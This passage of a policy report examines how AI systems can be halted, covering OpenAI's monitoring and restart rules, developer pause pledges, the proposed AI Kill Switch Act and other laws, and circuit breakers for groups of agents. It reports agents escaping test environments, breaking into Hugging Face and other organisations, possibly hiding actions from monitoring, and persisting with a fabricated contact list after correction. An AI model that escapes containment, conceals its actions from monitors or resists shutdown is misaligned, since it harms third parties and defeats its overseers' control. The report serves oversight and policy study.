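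OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions for restarting. Unlike the operator of a nuclear reactor, it needed no regulator's permission. It announced the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

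### The automatic stop for customers' agents

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build on its models. The customer's program sends requests to the model and carries out the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these customers, describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If the system finds a possible problem, it can block the rest of the conversation.

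Whether it can do so depends on how the customer's program connects to the model.

| Type of request | Monitored? | Automatic stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses interface, using one of three features that let OpenAI link successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses interface, without any of those features | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions interface | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

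OpenAI can stop a conversation only if it can recognise the next request as part of that conversation. Signing up for alerts does not also give a customer the automatic stop, so a firm could receive warnings about an agent that keeps running.

The system acts after the fact because it reviews the agent's work separately, while the agent keeps working. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent misreads the request and starts deleting real ones at 40 per second. The monitor finishes its review after 20 seconds and blocks the next request, but the agent has already deleted 800 records. The block prevents any further deletions the model would have ordered, but the company can recover the 800 records only if it has a backup. OpenAI cannot restore them because the deletions took place in the company's own systems.

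OpenAI warns that the message that a block is in place shows only that the system registered the block, not that the agent's work has stopped. The customer's program may still have actions waiting to run, so OpenAI tells customers to stop sending them, keep the relevant records and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. Customers have no general way to resume a blocked conversation. This strict restart rule could be expensive for a customer whose agent was halfway through a long task when a false alarm stopped it.

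A check before each action would prevent more harm than one afterward, just as a trading firm's hard block prevents more than an alert about a completed trade. OpenAI offers such a check in Codex, its coding agent, where a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. In early experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. It slows every action it covers, which is probably why OpenAI limits it to those that need special permission. For other consequential actions, OpenAI advises customers to require a person's approval.

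### Whether a developer's promise to halt is credible

Before any of this happened, OpenAI had promised to pause. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for hacking, called Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

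OpenAI slowed down on evidence it called preliminary and accepted delays to its most important training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, although in its announcement it named that incident and Astra's abilities as the two reasons for urgency. The September pause covered more of its work. Both pauses are evidence that the company will stop expensive activity when it sees a serious problem.

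Both pauses were also short and partial, and OpenAI decided what they covered and when they ended. Work on products continued in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. When OpenAI announced the August pause, it also said it would revise the framework that had required the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also covered this plan. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover training as well as release. But OpenAI can change its thresholds whenever it likes, whereas US exchanges need the SEC's approval to change their 7% limit.

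Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the world could become less safe. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

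Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for a long pause, because a developer that stops for a year may lose its influence over a technology that others keep building. The argument is much weaker for a halt of a few hours or days. Stopping one misbehaving run delays a developer very little, and a rival's progress doesn't justify letting an agent stay inside someone else's systems. If a developer has working tools to stop a run, its promise to do so after an unresolved alert is therefore easier to believe than a promise to stop developing a model.

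In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By late September, TechSpot reported, Anthropic had acknowledged that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into three organisations. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic described further cases of its model Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. It judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

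That halt removed internet access from every internal evaluation at Anthropic, while OpenAI's stopped training and tool use for particular models. Removing internet access lets most testing continue and does not depend on a monitor detecting trouble in time, so a developer can keep the restriction in place for longer. It is not a complete safeguard, because OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in ExploitGym either, and they found a way to reach it twice in six weeks.

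Outsiders can check very little of this. Covino and colleagues pointed out that public knowledge of such incidents depends on what companies choose to disclose, and that existing state laws probably would not have required a report on this one. The incident has since led to a Senate investigation. OpenAI could make its promise easier to test by publishing, every few months, how many of its most severe alerts staff received, how many they cleared as false, and, for the rest, how long each run continued before it stopped.

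## Government powers to stop AI systems

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government improvised this halt using export-control law, which restricts the technology that foreigners may receive. Within weeks, members of Congress proposed laws that would let the government stop AI systems directly.

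### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Perez explains that Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The order came three days later. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

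The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It cited national security but gave Anthropic no details of its concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

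The models returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Access resumed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

| Part of a halt procedure | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A demonstrated bypass, with no standard written beforehand |
| Authority | The Commerce Department, on a legal basis it did not state |
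| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, every user in practice |
| Duration | No end date made public |
| Preservation of evidence | No duty made public |
| Restart rule | None made public beforehand; access returned after Anthropic blocked the bypass |
| Post-halt review | None made public |

A ban by nationality would have left much of the danger in place, because a way around the safeguards works as well for an American as for a foreigner. The government probably chose this kind of ban because export law covers only foreign access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a similar order less disruptive, but Americans could still use a way around the safeguards.

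Outsiders cannot tell whether the halt was justified, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. The models became available again after Anthropic blocked the bypass. This suggests that the bypass was the government's real concern, but it is not evidence that the bypass was dangerous.

Governments can act on early evidence and still act openly. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. Its emergency order cited the statute that authorized it and let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The order set no return date, but the agency published the repairs each plane needed before any of them carried passengers again.

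No comparable statute exists for AI. In June OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and under protest, but the delay was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, a power the government currently lacks.

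The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, which should keep the limits from going out of date as the Dow's point limits did before 1997.

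Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. According to the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Act would establish this graduated response. However, the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider making it mandatory and to consider the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

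The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
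- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require recommendations.

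A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the request does not suspend the order. If an order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The company may also appeal to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considers the case.

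Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million from its system would owe that much in fines after 25 days.

The bill gives an order no expiry date, sets no conditions for restarting and does not require the Secretary to revisit the decision. The reactor rule also leaves a plant off indefinitely, but it specifies what the operator must do before asking for permission to restart.

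### The bill and the incidents that its sponsors cite

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawal and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, but it is not well suited to either.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the problem that OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped, so the bill might not cover their escape. The sponsors could reply that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers could argue that the whole run counted as a structured test.

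The revenue test may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI never sold access to the research model behind most of the breach, so it earned no revenue from that model, and on a strict reading the bill would not cover it. The bill would probably also exclude the escape of 20 September, which happened during training rather than testing, because it too involved a research model.

Even if the bill had applied, the emergency power would have come too late. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and OpenAI was already stopping its agents two days before it disclosed its role. The duty to preserve records also starts only with a government order, so it would not have bound a company that stopped its own system before receiving one. The requirement that companies be able to stop their systems might have helped more if it had covered internal models, because OpenAI needed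 ten days to find and stop every version of the research model.

The June case has a different problem, because tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is misuse, and misuse alone is not a covered incident. The Secretary would have needed evidence that the model had concealed something, escaped control or caused great harm, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm.

The mismatch with the events of July arose because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The date also weakens the claim in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Congress could fix the definition by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer or account outside the test, and by covering a large developer's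 internal models whether or not they earn money.

### Other bills and existing laws

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that such an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

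The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This trigger is vaguer than the list in the Kill Switch Act, but it allows a halt before harm occurs and covers development as well as products. It could therefore have applied to OpenAI's internal tests, if officials had known about them and thought the risk catastrophic.

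Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is already law, though its duties do not yet apply. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system assigns a person who can press it. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority access to the button. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a system, but that is a separate, slower power. The duty to provide the button can also pass to a company that rebrands or substantially modifies the system, and that company may be less able to stop it than the original developer.

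In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to life or body, though the recipient may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body prepares to use it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also order a suspension.

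| Measure | Who decides on the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland Security; the company carries it out | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The company | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September; separate House bill introduced on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | The commerce secretary | Introduced in the House in July |
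| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person assigned by the organisation using the system | Law, with its duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | The head of any central agency | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | In force since March 2026 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new European dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

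California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These laws do not give the offices that receive the reports the power to stop a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but the governor vetoed it.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a system.

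### What stops harmful AI systems in practice

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 using the same written instructions. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

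| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 (80%) |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

The 80% figure needs careful reading because Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. A fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 therefore counts as having no stop, although it was over before anyone could have intervened. The database also collects failures, so a system that someone stopped quietly in time is less likely to appear in it.

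Perez next examined the 972 incidents in which no one stopped the system. In 340 of them, someone could have. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez concluded that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem.

This conclusion is the least secure part of the study. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez has no measure of how often they agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. Under his instructions, fake images and similar content spread through online platforms also counted as a legal gap. He acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would call many of these cases technical.

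The result reverses for systems that act with little supervision, where technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, however, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study gives little direct evidence about agents like OpenAI's. It does offer some support for requiring companies to build the means of stopping their systems, as the Kill Switch Act would, rather than only giving officials the power to order a stop.

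Perez's other study, the survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies, found binding stop provisions in only seven. That proportion depends heavily on what he included. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and others are voluntary standards or company policies, which have no legal force. Seven is almost half of the other 15 national and regional measures. He also left out laws on particular activities, such as the vehicle codes that already let regulators take driverless cars off the road.

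Only three of the seven laws provide for stopping a system while it runs: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of Korea's two laws. The other four provide for stopping a service or a particular use. California's, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

### Who should hold the power to stop

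Critics of the American bills object that no single switch exists. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. An agent's model and the program that carries out its actions usually run on different firms' servers, so stopping one can leave the other running.

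Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the Kill Switch Act, each company would carry out orders on its own systems, and Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers. This is a reasonable approach for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because once the developer stops the model, every agent built on it stops receiving new output. Arguing for the bill in an August interview, reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu stressed "advanced closed-weight models", which developers keep to themselves. The bill's stopping requirements cannot reach copies that have already left a developer's control, whether through theft or through release for anyone to download.

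A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the system. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that shutdowns could disrupt businesses overnight if officials used them too aggressively or without clear standards. The bill lists milder measures that the Secretary could require instead, including a return to an earlier version, but the Secretary does not have to choose them. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 is a poor guide to the possible damage because the model had been public for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

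Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He is probably right about speed, since OpenAI's agents had broad control at Hugging Face within a day, and an emergency order requires a report, a finding and consultation with two other officials. The first halt therefore has to come from the company or an automatic control, and the government's power is a backstop for when a company cannot or will not stop its system.

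Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power, and thinks that companies might do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. Lieu argues that the government already stops AI systems, but does so "awkwardly" through export law, and that a statute would give it clear authority and a process. The bill would limit officials more than they were in June, since it requires a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and allows an appeal to a court. But it would not stop the government from using export controls again whenever it found the new conditions inconvenient.

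Leaving the decision entirely to companies, as Kennedy proposes, avoids political misuse but relies on the people who have the most to lose from a stop. OpenAI's staff had grounds to halt their tests in June but let them continue. A government power to stop systems helps in such a case only if officials learn of the danger in time, so a shorter reporting deadline may matter as much as the power.

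Courts can check a government halt, but not always effectively. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the judge's order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

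An expiry date on emergency orders would protect companies better than an appeal alone. Congress could make an order lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary showed a court that the danger remained and named the repairs that would end it. The system would stay off while the evidence was freshest, and the government, not the company, would have to justify keeping it off longer.

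## Whether automatic halts can contain failures among many AI agents

Being able to stop one AI system is of limited use when a failure involves many agents. Perez recounts that in OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping any one agent would have left hundreds running. Researchers and officials have proposed automatic halts for whole groups of agents, including some borrowed directly from stock markets.

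### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a circuit breaker for a marketplace in which agents with different owners hire each other to do tasks. A group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone, so testing each agent separately could miss the danger. Their breaker would work in four steps:

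1. Monitors track signs of a runaway process, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.
2. When a measure crosses its limit, the system first slows the agents or the part of the marketplace involved. It charges more for each transaction or limits how many requests they can send.
3. At the most severe level, it pauses all non-essential agent activity across the marketplace.
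4. Any halt automatically sends the problem for analysis. Full operation resumes once the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Suppose agents in the marketplace normally make 2,000 transactions a minute, and one group of 50 suddenly makes 5,000. The breaker could limit that group to 100 a minute while the other agents keep trading. If other groups also sped up, it could pause the whole marketplace.

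The restart rule is stricter than the one for American stocks, which reopen after a 15-minute halt whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. It is closer to the rule for nuclear reactors. But Tomašev and colleagues do not specify who decides that a problem is contained, or what happens if the analysis takes a week.

They also want authorised overseers to be able to stop any agent together with all the work it has delegated. Some of these overseers would be programs, because people would react too slowly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain what happens otherwise. A supervising agent starts several sub-agents and gives each a task. Someone stops the supervisor, and the sub-agents keep running with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend three controls:

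- When a supervising agent shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- Each agent has a limited lifespan and stops when its time runs out.
- The platform caps the number of sub-agents running at once, their rate of requests and the resources they use.

If a supervisor starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, 111 agents are running. Stopping only the supervisor leaves 110 running. A shutdown signal should reach them all, but a faulty sub-agent in the middle layer could fail to pass it on to its own ten. A 30-minute lifespan would stop those ten anyway, unless they could start replacements before their time ran out. A cap on how many agents can be started would limit those replacements and, unlike a halt, would limit the damage even if nobody noticed that anything was wrong.

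Limits on speed and numbers do not cover every failure. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that were organising an event together in mid-2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This failure was too slow to trigger a breaker based on transaction rates. A record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have been more useful.

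Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given simpler advice to organisations that use agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published the advice on 20 August 2026 as a stopgap until formal guidance is ready. The NCSC advises organisations to run agents in an isolated environment and make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agents they are. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should also always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately when someone detects or reports an incident.

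This is a kill switch rather than an automatic circuit breaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that earlier NCSC guidance told organisations to decide before deployment who can use the switch, who monitors the agent and who reviews incidents. The agency does not expect a kill switch to be enough. After the summer's incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in an NCSC statement that relying only on detection after the fact would not be enough.

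### Market-wide stops for AI trading

The comparison with markets is closest when the agents are themselves traders. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries that trading agents might respond in the same way to the same event and make a sell-off worse. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested using simulations to study whether markets need a guardrail that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose one as policy.

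The Bank has returned to the subject several times since. In September its governor called for an AI kill switch, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different firms respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). These are mostly warnings about the future. In April the committee had found that firms were not yet using agents in ways that endangered the whole financial system, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

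It is not obvious what a special stop for AI would add to existing circuit breakers, which respond to prices and so work the same way whether people or AI models are selling. A new stop would be most useful if it covered something different, such as by halting one faulty model at every firm that uses it. Exchanges would then need to know which model was behind each order. This seems feasible, since European trading firms already have to record which algorithm produced an order. But if AI agents were also placing most of the buy orders, stopping them could leave a market with no buyers, as happened in some stocks during the Flash Crash.

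The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulation of AI traders with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with managers based on large language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster also lists the amplification of shocks under stress and ways of influencing the agents' behaviour as topics of study.

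BIS listed Project Logos as ongoing in June 2026 and appears to have published no results by early December, so the project offers no evidence yet for or against a market-wide stop. It also focuses mainly on how fund managers choose investments, which is a slower activity than the trading that caused the Flash Crash.

Two other experiments give a rough idea of what to expect. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into a trading game in which people tend to create price bubbles. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, and their final results varied less than people's, which suggests that their strategies did too. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic studies of herding and found that models relied more on their own information than on what others were doing. But the models followed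 the herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit.

Agents that do not copy each other can still act alike if they use the same model and receive the same news. The portfolio insurers of 1987 also acted alike without imitating anyone. The two experiments therefore do not refute Breeden's worry, and neither tests whether a halt would help.

The other proposals are also at an early stage. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of their breaker and write that many of their measures still need to be fully developed. Reid and colleagues recommend testing a complete group of agents by deliberately breaking parts of it, for example by making sub-agents unavailable or corrupting their output. Such tests seem essential, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 even though it had only one run to stop.

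### How far a failure spreads before the halt

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of a halt matters. Suppose a harmful instruction passes from agent to agent, and the number of affected systems doubles every *d* minutes. Let *T* be the total time needed to detect the failure, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. For each system affected at the start, the number affected by the time the halt takes effect is about:

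2^(T/d)

| Doubling time | 60-minute response | Automatic stop after 15-minute detection | Automatic stop within 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 64 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 minutes | 4,096 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 2 minutes | about 1 billion | 181 | 1.4 |

OpenAI's August targets allow 60 minutes, which is adequate if failures double every hour but far too long if they double every five minutes. The middle column is based on the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitors took to raise the alarm in September. Automating the stop removes the time spent deciding, but a fast failure can still grow a hundredfold before a slow monitor detects it.

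These doubling times are assumptions. The imaginary contact list spread over days, but agents that break into other computers automatically might spread much faster. Growth also slows once few vulnerable systems are left, so the figure of a billion means that the failure would reach every system it could before anyone acted.

The calculation supports slowing agents before stopping them. If cases double every 10 minutes and staff take 60 minutes to respond, each starting case becomes 64. If an automatic limit takes effect after five minutes and slows the doubling to every 20 minutes, each starting case becomes between nine and ten in the same hour, leaving staff with about a seventh as many systems to deal with.

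An incomplete halt may only delay the failure. If it stops 90% of the affected agents and the rest keep spreading at the same rate, doubling every 10 minutes, the failure returns to its earlier size after 3.3 doublings, or 33 minutes. Stopping 99% extends the delay to 66 minutes. The delay helps only if people use it to find the remaining agents or repair the weakness that lets them spread.

A fast halt also helps little when many agents fail at the same moment. If a faulty update reaches 1,000 agents at once, even a one-minute response leaves at least 1,000 affected. Releasing updates in stages protects better against this, as CrowdStrike learned from its faulty update in July 2024.

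### False alarms when many agents are running

A halt that takes effect within a minute leaves no time to check whether the alarm is right. This matters more as the number of agents grows, because even an accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if real failures are rare.

Suppose a company carries out 100,000 agent runs a day and one in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, which makes ten real failures. Its monitor catches nine of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags a harmless run:

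| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real failures caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

At a 1% error rate, staff who spent half an hour on each alarm would need about 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. They would find nothing wrong more than 99% of the time. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers in this position tend to approve things by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds the cap. This is in effect a circuit breaker that trips when reviewers are over capacity. They also suggest planting known failures among the alarms to measure how many the reviewers catch.

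The company could require a second monitor to flag a run before halting it. If that monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, false alarms drop from 1,000 a day to ten, and both monitors flag about eight of the ten real failures. But their mistakes would probably overlap. Both might wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless behaviour, especially if the company built them from the same model.

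How much work a false alarm disrupts depends mostly on the scope of the halt. If each alarm stopped only the run that caused it, the company would lose about 1% of its runs. If each alarm stopped every agent, there would be a halt every 86 seconds. A halt of the whole system therefore needs stronger evidence, such as many alarms close together. In this example, an average of about seven alarms arrive every ten minutes. If the company divided the day into ten-minute periods and stopped every agent after 20 alarms in one of them, chance alone would cause a halt only about twice a year.

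That estimate assumes that false alarms are unrelated, but they often would be related. A harmless software update could make thousands of agents behave strangely at once and trigger a halt. Even so, the estimate gives a reason to halt single runs quickly on weak evidence and whole systems only on strong evidence.

The NCSC applies a similar principle to automated cyber defence, where a wrong response can break the system it was supposed to protect. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has a framework for identifying the least risky defensive actions, so that organisations can automate those first. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, added that researchers still need ways to prove that a "low risk" action is in fact low risk.

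### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, each with a typical example:

| Kind of stop | Example | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | An abrupt stop can cause an accident, so trained staff follow a set order |
| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects the others, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate |
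| Distributed | AI agents | Several parties can each stop a part, nobody can stop the whole, and the system may work around the halt |

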